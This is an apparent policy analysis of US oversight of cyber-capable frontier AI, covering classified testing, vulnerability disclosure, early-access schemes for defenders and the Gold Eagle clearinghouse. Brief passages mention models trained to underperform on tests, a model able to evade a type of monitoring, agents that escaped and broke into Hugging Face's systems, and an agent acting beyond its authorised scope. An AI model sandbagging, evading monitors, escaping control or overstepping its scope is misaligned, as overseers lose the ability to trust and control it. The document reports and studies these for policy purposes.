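During a test, a model might find a software flaw that the maker does not know about. The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell the maker. The White House published the charter for this process in November 2017.

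An agency that discovers a new flaw submits it to a secretariat run by the NSA, with a recommendation to disclose it or keep it secret. The secretariat notifies the other agencies in the process, which include the CIA and the Homeland Security, Commerce and Treasury departments. They have five working days to respond. If the agencies cannot agree, an interagency board decides, by majority vote if necessary. It considers how widely people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is for intelligence or law enforcement. After a decision to disclose, the government aims to inform the vendor within seven working days. Every year, it reviews each decision to keep a flaw secret.

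Classified tests could help the board better estimate how likely others are to find a flaw. Suppose a secret flaw is worth 10 units to the intelligence agencies and would cause 60 units of harm if a hostile group found it. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected harm is 3 units, so the board keeps the flaw secret. Then a commercial model finds the flaw in four of ten test runs. Anyone with a similar model might do the same. If the chance rises to 40%, the expected harm becomes 24 units, and the board should disclose the flaw.

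The NSA could test each new model on software containing flaws that the government has kept secret, then send any flaws the model finds back to the board. Only a classified test can do this, which may be the best argument for having one.

The process has gaps, however, because the charter allows exceptions where the government has agreements with private partners, such as nondisclosure agreements. The June order calls for nondisclosure requirements to protect developers, which could, if too broad, cover flaws that a developer's model finds in someone else's software. The framework should state that the requirements do not cover those flaws.

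The charter also excludes badly configured systems, which attacking agents often exploit, and it was not written for findings about AI models. If testers learn that a model can evade a whole type of monitoring, no particular vendor has a flaw to fix, but many organisations would want a warning. The number of flaws is another problem. In its first public count, the government reported disclosing 39 flaws through the process in 2023. Committees can discuss that many individually, but not the hundreds that a frontier model might find in a few weeks.

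### The American AI Security Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, want to make early testing compulsory. MeriTalk describes their American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November 2026. The main differences from the order are as follows:

| | Executive order | American AI Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty | None; it may offer access | Give the NSA access to the model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans |
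| Models | Those above a classified threshold | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department regulations |
| Risks tested | Advanced cyber capabilities | Serious cyber threats, and help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| Timing | Before release to trusted partners | Before first release, and before deployment after a substantial modification |
| Time limit | Up to 30 days | 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension |
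| After the review | Developer may release the model | Release generally depends on carrying out the NSA's recommendations |
| If the government is late | Developer may release the model | Developer may release the model |

The government may extend a review only once, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. If the government still hasn't finished the review by then, the developer may go ahead. This stops an agency from delaying a product by doing nothing, but it also means that an understaffed agency cannot enforce the law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of a similar plan for mandatory reviews by CAISI.

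Suppose five developers each submit four models or major updates a year, and a single NSA team needs 45 days per review. The team could finish about eight of the twenty submissions, and the developers could release the other twelve without a completed review. Three teams could handle all twenty if the submissions were spread evenly. A law with this kind of deadline therefore needs a budget for staff.

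Congress could also set a different default, under which a developer could release the model to trusted partners as soon as the government misses its deadline, and to the public after a further fixed delay. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for compulsory reviews and proposes releasing models in tiers, with trusted defenders treated separately.

"Substantial modification" also needs a careful definition. If the regulations covered only retraining, a developer could release a much more powerful harness without a review. If they covered every new tool, the NSA would have more reviews than it could finish.

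The bill would also leave the NSA as the judge. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. That is a good argument for involving the NSA in classified tests, but most cyber tests do not need classified material. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, who wants AI oversight in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned".

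### Combining public, private and classified tests

Developers can train on a public test, while a classified test requires everyone else to trust the tester. As a middle option, an independent body could keep the tasks private and publish the scores.

Companies already give some outsiders this sort of access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The evaluators can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, such as source code and unfinished models. Companies that signed the White House's voluntary AI accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

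These arrangements are useful, but the Associated Press notes that companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes between checking whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions and testing with independent methods. An auditor could do the first well and still miss an attack that the developer had not considered. The private level should use independent methods, with its own tasks and public money.

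CAISI could run it if Congress gave the centre more money and independence. The draft Great American AI Act of June 2026 would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. But CAISI is not yet independent enough, because its staff report informally to the White House and its test results stay unpublished.

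The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres work mainly for government sponsors and do not depend on AI developers for income. The federation wants the defence department to choose them, but the NSA belongs to that department, so a chosen centre would be more independent of AI developers than of the NSA. A centre sponsored by a civilian agency would avoid this problem. NIST established one for cybersecurity in 2014, run by the non-profit MITRE.

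The three levels could work like this:

| Level | Who sees the tasks | Who sees the results | What it decides | How it calibrates the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone | Which models need private tests | Uses a random half of each new batch of tasks |
| Private | The independent body's staff and vetted visiting researchers | Anyone sees the scores; developers and agencies see the details | Whether public scores are reliable, and which models need classified tests | Uses the other half of the batch, then lends its tasks to the classified level |
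| Classified | Cleared staff from the NSA, CISA and CAISI | Agencies and cleared congressional committees; the public learns the decision | Whether a model is covered | Runs the private tasks alongside its own |

Others have proposed several of these parts. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* recommends classified tests with a public screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The Federation of American Scientists proposes independent assessors but leaves the final decision to cleared agencies. The draft Great American AI Act includes a shared testbed programme and would have independent organisations audit developers under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). The three-level structure, the random division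 of tasks and the rules for comparing results are a new synthesis that nobody has tried.

Dividing the tasks at random makes the public and private halves about equally difficult. If there are enough tasks, a large gap between a model's two scores therefore suggests that it trained on the public ones. Chance would produce a gap as large as 80% against 60% about one time in eleven with 30 tasks in each half, but only about one time in 500 with 100 in each. Testers would have to use the same harness, budget and version of the model for both halves. Otherwise the gap might arise only because the public version refuses more requests.

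The classified tests can include tasks from the private level, but classified tasks would have to be declassified before they could be used at the private level. The NSA could therefore run the private tasks on every model it tests. Suppose it declares models that score 78% and 85% on the private tasks to be covered, but not those that score 41% and 64%. A developer could then expect a model that scores 90% to be covered and one that scores 30% not to be, without learning anything about the classified tasks. If its model scored between 64% and 78%, the developer would have to ask the NSA.

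A developer could abuse this by training a model to underperform on tests so that it scores just below the range. The independent body could check for this by training the model further on similar tasks and seeing whether its score jumps.

The two levels will sometimes give different results. The NSA might decide that a model with a private score of 90% is not covered, perhaps because it fails against the defences on real military networks. The agency should then have to explain the decision in writing to the cleared committees and the independent body's cleared staff. Both groups could check whether the private tasks were too easy or the classified test had a fault.

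## Early access to restricted models for defenders

Under the June 2026 order, a developer and the government can jointly choose trusted partners who get a covered model before the public. AI companies had begun making such choices on their own two months earlier. The practice, known as differential access, gives defenders earlier or fuller use of a cyber-capable model than the public gets. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, a memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes it as a way to give defenders time to prepare.

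Anthropic and OpenAI both give defenders early access to restricted models, which have found thousands of serious software flaws. But this probably puts defenders only a few months ahead of attackers. A software company can fix its code in that time, but many hospitals and utilities cannot install the patches that quickly without help.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic expected them to search their own and open-source code for flaws, secure individual machines and run penetration tests.

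Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits mostly pay for finding flaws, and the much smaller donations help maintainers deal with them.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. The power, water and healthcare industries had been poorly represented until then. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it selected partners for which a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

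This rule favours the makers of widely used software, whose fixes protect many customers at once. It gives low priority to a company that writes control software for thirty water utilities, even if nobody else can fix that software.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes an expanded three-tier scheme through which security staff have been able to apply for access since 6 October. Existing Glasswing members are moving to the highest tier. An individual researcher must show a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. A company's red team, which attacks its employer's systems with permission, must show evidence of its skills, such as professional certifications or a past test report, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. The company must also attest that it does background checks and controls its staff's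 devices. An attestation is weaker than an inspection, but Anthropic also keeps usage records by default to look for abuse.

### What Glasswing found

In the first weeks, Anthropic reported thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in FFmpeg, a video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. By June, Anthropic said its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity.

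Anthropic reported these totals itself and did not release the underlying data, as Aspen Digital, the technology policy programme of the Aspen Institute, notes. Outside evidence gives the totals some support but does not confirm the figure of 10,000. Maintainers have patched the flaws that Anthropic described in detail, so those flaws were real. Mosk's study of public records found that companies with early access more than doubled their disclosures relative to companies without it.

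Mythos Preview found flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers patched them. By 22 May, it had produced 23,019 findings in more than 1,000 projects, and 1,587 of these findings had proved to be real flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 to maintainers, who had patched 75, or about 14%. The count came only six weeks after the launch, so many repairs were probably still under way. But several maintainers had already asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up.

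### Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI admits more kinds of users through its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which checks who applicants are and what work they do, then relaxes the model's safeguards for them. In May 2026 the scheme had three levels. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for it. The version for vetted defenders wrote the exploit and a test server to try it on, but refused to attack a live machine. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialists, would do that.

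Days later OpenAI launched Daybreak, a broader programme that combines the models with a code-scanning tool and a network of security companies, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. Trusted Access became Daybreak's system of rules. In August OpenAI divided Daybreak into two tiers, Blue for general defensive work and Red for specialists who test exploits.

Many defenders had complained that frontier models refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as ways to bypass a login. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only to Red users, completed 95% of them. The general model completed 2% under Blue and 1.5% with its normal safeguards. Blue therefore does almost nothing for a professional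 penetration tester. The test provides little evidence about code review or malware analysis, the main uses of Blue.

The two companies' tiers now look like this:

| Tier | Who can apply | Permitted work |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits |
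| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users, after a review with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to incidents, checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations and individuals whose work needs it | Advanced research on flaws, testing exploits, authorised break-ins |

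OpenAI made its largest offer on 3 September, when *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and technical support. The company wants defenders to use it within six months. Those with priority include water and electricity operators, state and local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. The sum is hard to compare with a grant because OpenAI sets the price of its own models and does not say how much of the money will pay for staff to help defenders.

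OpenAI also reported that 2,000 approved "organizations and workspaces" were using Daybreak, and that utilities serving more than half the US population had attended a recent meeting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the second figure measures only meeting attendance.

In November OpenAI gave selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, its strongest model for this work. The company had already used it to find 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated high severity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) quotes a senior Firefox engineer who confirms that the model found serious new flaws and helped fix them. Mozilla's account is better evidence than OpenAI's because Mozilla has to do the repairs.

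The results for the Linux kernel are less clear. Help Net Security reports working exploits for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch describes 948 "potential issues" found for $1.2 million, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. If all 948 are real flaws, each cost about $1,270 to find, which is cheap compared with a specialist's time.

### How much time early access buys

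Early access helps only if defenders can find a flaw, repair it and install the repair before attackers have a similar model. Suppose a software company finds a flaw 30 days after getting the model and needs another 45 days to write and test a patch. Its customers then take 43 days to install it, the median time Aspen Digital cites for fully fixing flaws that CISA lists as already under attack. The total is 118 days, so a four-month lead would be just enough. A hospital that takes the average of 471 days to install patches would finish more than a year too late.

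Estimates of the lead range from three to twelve months. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to twelve months. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. Aspen Digital reports that Britain's AISI estimated GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, to be four to seven months behind. Open-weight models matter most because attackers can run them without supervision.

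A lag of four to seven months would have ended Mythos Preview's lead between August and November 2026. There are signs the lead had already shrunk by summer. In July the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack The Last Ones in one of ten runs, three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. Kimi K3 was still far behind the best American models on other tests.

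A good harness can shorten the lag further. Security engineer Niels Provos used a harness and ordinary commercial models to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's findings, according to Aspen Digital. This does not prove that the models are equally capable, because reproducing a known finding may be easier than discovering the flaw.

American companies can renew the lead by giving defenders a stronger model every few months. But each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. Firefox's developers had already used several generations of frontier models to harden the browser when GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 new flaws. So a single round of early access is not enough, and a utility that gets six months of free use may need to start again with the next model.

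Defenders' head start also helps only while a flaw stays secret. Once a patch is public, attackers can study it with whatever model they have. Aspen Digital cites a public tracker showing that the average time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in an attack is less than a day. Early access gives the software company time to write a patch in private, but its customers still have to install it quickly.

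### Who can repair the exposed software

Early access must also reach the people who maintain the exposed software. Large technology companies and major open-source projects are well covered, and both companies offering early access now accept individual open-source maintainers. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt identify a gap in coverage for software built for government agencies' own use. Commercial vendors cannot patch this code, so the government has to search it for vulnerabilities and write the fixes.

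Small operators often depend on contractors, so it matters whether approved users can use their access to serve others. In June 2026, OpenAI did not let approved users extend their access to customers. A water utility without security staff would have had to apply for its own access, then find someone to operate the model. By September, OpenAI's partners offered more than 35 products and services that use the Daybreak models. Anthropic now lets approved security firms use their access to work for clients, who receive finished results reviewed by the firm's staff. This arrangement suits the utility better than its own account would, if it can pay the firm.

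Staff must also be able to judge what the model produces. Aspen Digital warns that many defenders have never researched flaws, and that a programme which hands out models without people to check the findings "delivers noise without signal". OpenAI's pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports state and local security teams, addresses this by combining access with training and practical help. The pilot is starting with a small group of public bodies and water systems.

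### The June restriction

In June the government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models with little warning. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June as a version of its strongest class of models, with safeguards added against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions and was open only to a small group of vetted partners.

The Commerce Secretary then imposed export restrictions on both models. Aspen Digital dates the order to 12 June. Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* dates it to 13 June and says it barred foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

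Homeland Security Newswire gives two reported reasons for the ban: unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models, and users could in limited cases bypass the safeguards on public ones. Aspen Digital mentions only the bypass. After the ban ended, Anthropic published tests of the bypass on other, less capable commercial models. Aspen Digital reads this as an indirect challenge to the case for the ban.

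A short suspension can make sense when nobody knows how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, just as an agency might take a server offline while it investigates an intrusion. A ban by nationality is harder to justify because it does not repair the safeguards, and a criminal with a stolen American account could pass a nationality check. The ban also affects foreign engineers at American companies and maintainers abroad whose code American hospitals use.

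Defenders' losses are difficult to estimate. Critics had complained that Fable 5 refused all security questions and passed them to weaker models, so its absence probably delayed little security work. The vetted users of Mythos 5 had more to lose, since eighteen days is 9% to 15% of a four-to-seven-month lead. Some could have continued with older models, which the order did not name.

Access returned for "a set of US organizations", according to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The notice does not mention partners in other countries, who may have waited longer.

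The uncertainty may have done more damage than the lost days. Aspen Digital reports that organisations now have to plan for losing a frontier model at any time, through government action or a company's own restrictions. A hospital will hesitate to build its defences around a model that could suddenly become unavailable. A reasonable precaution is to keep a second model ready, such as one that can run on the organisation's own computers.

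In July, OpenAI's escaped agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's investigators turned to commercial models for help, but the safeguards blocked their requests, so they fell back on GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. They might have avoided the problem by joining a trusted-access scheme beforehand, since a victim cannot spend two days applying during an attack.

### Wider or tighter access

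Homeland Security Newswire argues for giving restricted models to as many defenders as possible, even if some attackers get them too. It compares the models with open-source software, where having more people look at the code can make everyone safer. Aspen Digital adds that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can examine their own systems freely. If attackers will soon have similar open-weight models, strict limits mainly slow defenders.

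Early results suggest that a weaker model available to many defenders can sometimes produce more repairs than a stronger one restricted to a few. Users of Claude Security, a product based on the public model Opus 4.8, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to CyberScoop, while Glasswing's first six weeks produced 75 open-source patches. The comparison favours the public product, because companies repairing their own code do not have to wait for volunteers.

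The argument for tighter limits starts from the same reports of leaks that led to the June restriction. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that a restricted model is an attractive target, and that its security depends on the developer, its contractors and every partner. If each organisation had a 0.1% chance per month of losing control of an account, the chance of at least one loss in a month would be about 18% with 200 organisations and about 86% with 2,000.

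A stolen account is less serious than a stolen copy of the model, because the company can close the account. The damage done before then depends on what the account gives access to. In one of OpenAI's published examples, a user asks for a tool that gets around a Mac's password store and decrypts browser cookies, and only the Red model complies. A thief could use that tool for the same reasons a penetration tester might need it, to get at stored passwords and cookies.

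Even a legitimate user's agent can exceed its authority. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6 Cyber left an out-of-scope service alone in 99.93% of tests when it was given no safety instructions, and in all tests when it was given them. Without those instructions, 10,000 similar runs would include about seven violations. OpenAI recommends isolating the agent from working systems and reviewing its actions, which takes skills that small organisations often lack.

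The disagreement is partly about different tasks. The case is strong for giving almost any identifiable defender a model that reviews code, explains alerts and tests patches, because public and open-weight models already do much of this. Using a model to attack live systems calls for tighter checks. Both companies' tiers follow this division, but The Vanguard USA reports complaints from some researchers that Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers with unrestricted open-weight models. The companies could test this complaint by publishing how often their models refuse ordinary defensive requests, since those rates matter to more users than OpenAI's figures for advanced requests.

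Selective access also gives Anthropic and OpenAI influence over which security firms can offer the best tools, as Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes. A firm they turn down may lose customers to a rival they accepted. Anthropic itself suggested in April that an independent body might eventually run large projects of this kind.

### Proposals for a larger government role

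The IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt has the broadest plan. They want the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council to lead a task force that would decide which federal systems and infrastructure operators most need access. The National Cyber Director and OMB would then negotiate agreements with AI companies that cover current and future models. Agencies would search their own software for vulnerabilities, and CISA and the NSA would try out automated penetration testing on federal networks.

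The memo is strongest on what happens after defenders get access. A hospital often cannot shut down a system to patch it, so the memo proposes that the national laboratories, AI companies and operators build tools that recommend other protections, such as isolating the system. But it does not include a budget, and it underestimates how hard it was to run most of the systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which it recommends using.

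Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt warned that Mythos cost about 25 times as much to run as smaller models. That concern is now less serious because the listed price has fallen by 68%, from $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview to starting prices of $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2. For a small utility, the cost of staff who can use the model may now matter more than the cost of the model.

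Kertai and Castro (2026), in *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, propose extending Glasswing's approach to energy, water, transport and healthcare. Writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, they ask Congress for a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits but do not specify who would provide the matching money. Federal funds would go further if AI companies provided it, but the programme would favour large hospital groups over town waterworks if operators had to. One-time funding is also a poor fit because models keep finding new flaws.

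The AI Cyber Defense Act is aimed more directly at small operators. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced it with two Republican and two other Democratic co-sponsors on 21 September 2026, after a series of attacks on water systems. Starks (2026), in *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*, reports that the bill would authorise $100 million for a CISA pilot from 2027 to 2031. CISA would give infrastructure operators free AI tools and technical help, with priority for non-profit, publicly owned, rural and small organisations.

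At $20 million a year, the pilot could support 400 operators if each needed $10,000 of model use and $40,000 of expert help annually. If AI companies donated the model use, it could support 500. Federal money would therefore be most useful for paying experts, because the companies' credits do not automatically include expert help. The pilot would also last longer than OpenAI's offer, which the company hopes defenders will use up by about March 2027. But Congress would have to pass the bill and appropriate the money, and CISA has lost staff and funding.

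The National Cyber Director's office runs the administration's own pilot for water systems in Texas. Companies volunteer security and AI services, and Starks reports criticism that the pilot has no significant budget. Volunteers can start quickly, which is useful while defenders still have a lead over attackers, but they can also leave when the publicity fades or paying customers need their staff. The pilot could test which kinds of help work, though a utility cannot plan several years of maintenance around it.

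Any federal agreement with an AI company should also address the problem that arose in June. It could guarantee notice before the company withdraws a model, name a replacement, and let approved operators keep access during an export restriction unless their own accounts are the risk. The pilots should report how many flaws each operator repaired, how long the repairs took and how many hours of expert help they needed, because the number of approved accounts would not show whether a water system had become safer.

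## Gold Eagle: a national clearinghouse for flaws found by AI

AI models find software flaws faster than maintainers repair them, and companies that search the same program often report the same flaw. Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate the searching, check the findings and help distribute patches. The administration announced the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on 14 July 2026, twelve days after the order's deadline. It can save maintainers a lot of time sorting reports, but it adds little capacity to repair flaws. Companies that report flaws to it rely on legal protections that expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends them again.

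### One report, from submission to installation

Suppose a bank's security team uses a frontier model to check an open-source program that reads scanned documents. The model finds that a malformed file can make the program run an attacker's code. Thousands of hospitals and utilities use the same program.

The bank has no duty to tell the clearinghouse. Most people who find a flaw write to the software's maintainers first. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive he doesn't expect this to change. He sees Gold Eagle as a place for flaws that need national coordination. This flaw does, so the bank reports it and includes the file that triggers it.

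Published accounts disagree about where the report goes first. Mondaq's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* says it enters through the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE), a website where people who find flaws work with those who can fix them. CISA's fact sheet of 14 August, as summarised by ExecutiveGov, says it goes to Gold Eagle first and then to VINCE. CISA is more likely to be right, because VINCE serves CISA's own disclosure programme. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) says CISA wants people to keep using VINCE directly for traditional reports. Gold Eagle is therefore mainly an entry point for flaws found with AI.

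Gold Eagle then removes duplicate reports. Four other companies may have found the same flaw as the bank, each with a different malformed file. Their reports describe one flaw if a single repair would stop all the files from working. To validate the finding, someone can run the bank's file on a clean copy of the program. This identifies flaws that the model hallucinated and those that exist only in an old version.

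The next step is to rank the flaws. CISA and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which operates VINCE, already share a method for this, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, according to the National Law Review. It sorts flaws by urgency using questions such as whether attackers are already exploiting them, and doesn't assign a numerical score. The bank's flaw would probably rank high because an attacker could reach thousands of hospitals by emailing them a file.

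CERT/CC, part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated disclosures since 1988. It would open a case in VINCE and bring in the maintainers and the makers of any products that contain the program. These companies should publish their patches together, so that the first patch does not expose the others' customers.

The maintainers then write a fix or accept someone else's. At the launch, a senior White House official said that engineers from government and industry would help fix flaws, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The maintainers can decline this help or take months to use it.

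Finally, everyone who uses the program has to install the patch. A CISA directive issued days after the June order gives civilian federal agencies as little as three days to fix the most dangerous flaws, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The directive does not apply to private hospitals or utilities.

A flaw that becomes public normally gets a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so that everyone can refer to it by the same number. NIST's National Vulnerability Database adds details such as its severity. If attackers start using the flaw, CISA adds it to its list of exploited flaws, as it did with the GeoServer flaw in 2024. Gold Eagle does most of its work earlier, while few people know about the flaw, and it doesn't replace any of these lists.

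Gold Eagle could give existing vulnerability programmes more work at a bad time. NIST now adds details for only some flaws, which one industry leader attributes to lower staffing and funding, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports a plan to write CISA's part in the CVE programme into law after a contracting failure in 2025.

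### Who runs the clearinghouse

The Treasury leads and houses Gold Eagle. CISA helps run it and handles the resulting cases through its disclosure programme. The Pentagon's duties are less clear. The order requires the Treasury to consult the Secretary of War through the director of the NSA, and the Pentagon also sponsors the Software Engineering Institute.

The institute's status as a federally funded research and development centre suits this work. Such a centre must avoid conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies, so a software maker has less reason to fear that a rival will learn its secrets. But the National Law Review points out that these centres can work for agencies other than their sponsor only under limited authorities. That could affect this programme, because the Treasury leads it but depends on an institute sponsored by another department.

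At launch, the administration did not specify which agency would oversee daily operations or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CISA's August fact sheet described how reports reach VINCE. The administration should also state whether the NSA may use a reported flaw before the maker fixes it.

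### Why repair is the bottleneck

Suppose Gold Eagle receives 1,000 reports a week. If 40% are duplicates, 600 remain, and if half of those are valid, maintainers receive 300 real flaws. They fix 120, so the backlog grows by 180 a week and reaches 2,160 after 12 weeks. Doubling discovery and doubling repair have very different effects:

| Case | Valid flaws per week | Repairs per week | Backlog after 12 weeks | Wait for a new flaw, if maintainers fix the oldest first |
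|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 | 120 | 2,160 | 18 weeks |
| Twice the discovery | 600 | 120 | 5,760 | 48 weeks |
| Twice the repair | 300 | 240 | 720 | 3 weeks |

Gold Eagle can increase the number of repairs by saving maintainers' time. Suppose a repair takes ten hours and rejecting a duplicate or invalid report takes one. The 120 repairs then take 1,200 hours a week. Without the clearinghouse, maintainers would spend 700 of those hours rejecting such reports and would have time for only 50 repairs. Filtering out those reports would more than double the number of repairs, though the backlog would still grow.

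Ranking also helps by keeping urgent flaws out of the backlog, although the backlog stays as large as before. If 30 of the 300 weekly flaws are urgent, maintainers can fix those immediately and still repair 90 others. This works until more than 120 urgent flaws arrive in a week. It also depends on accurate ranking, which may fail if an attacker combines two flaws that each looked minor.

A second queue could form before the reports reach the maintainers. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC cannot afford enough analysts and that reports could wait weeks or months for review. If analysts could check only 400 of the 600 distinct reports each week, 2,400 would be waiting after 12 weeks. About 1,200 of those would describe real flaws that the clearinghouse had not yet passed on to the maintainers.

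A third queue forms at the installation of updates. *Microsoft Patch Tuesday July 2026* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that Microsoft's monthly update, released the day Gold Eagle launched, covered 622 flaws, not counting another 427 in Chromium, the open-source code behind its Edge browser. Customers still had to test and install the updates. A specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* says that CISA's list of exploited flaws has more than 1,600 entries and that federal agencies are missing its deadlines. In his view, coordination does not provide the engineers or planned downtime that repairs require.

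In its launch statement, the White House (2026) claims a speed and scale "never seen before" but does not say how many reports were received, cases opened or flaws repaired. Press accounts of CISA's August fact sheet do not give these numbers either. Moussouris advised officials to record a baseline at the start, because otherwise nobody will know whether Gold Eagle helped. The most useful figures would be the median times from report to vendor notification, from notification to patch, and from patch to installation on half of the affected machines.

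### Criticisms and official answers

Much of the criticism in August concerned who should do the work. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that Congress had given CISA the job of raising awareness of flaws. He wants the government to restore CISA's staff and partnerships instead of building something new. Moussouris added that researchers and software makers have worked with CERT/CC for decades but have no such relationship with the Treasury. CISA responds that it helps run the clearinghouse.

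One reason to involve the Treasury was that large banks were among the first users of Claude Mythos Preview. However, most of the people who have to repair open-source software do not work for banks, so CISA would be a better permanent lead if Congress restored its capacity. Stamos argues that the private sector already does the job well, though his company sells security products. Private coordination is also spread across separate projects, such as Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. If these projects do not share their findings, maintainers will get duplicate reports from the coordinators as well as the researchers.

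Another concern is that AI produces convincing reports of flaws that don't exist. CISA says that Gold Eagle validates reports, and Lorenc thinks the concern is becoming outdated because experienced users are now much better at telling real flaws from false ones. More accurate reports help discovery but add to the backlog. In the example, if 90% of the distinct reports were valid instead of 50%, maintainers would receive 540 real flaws a week and the backlog would reach 5,040 after 12 weeks.

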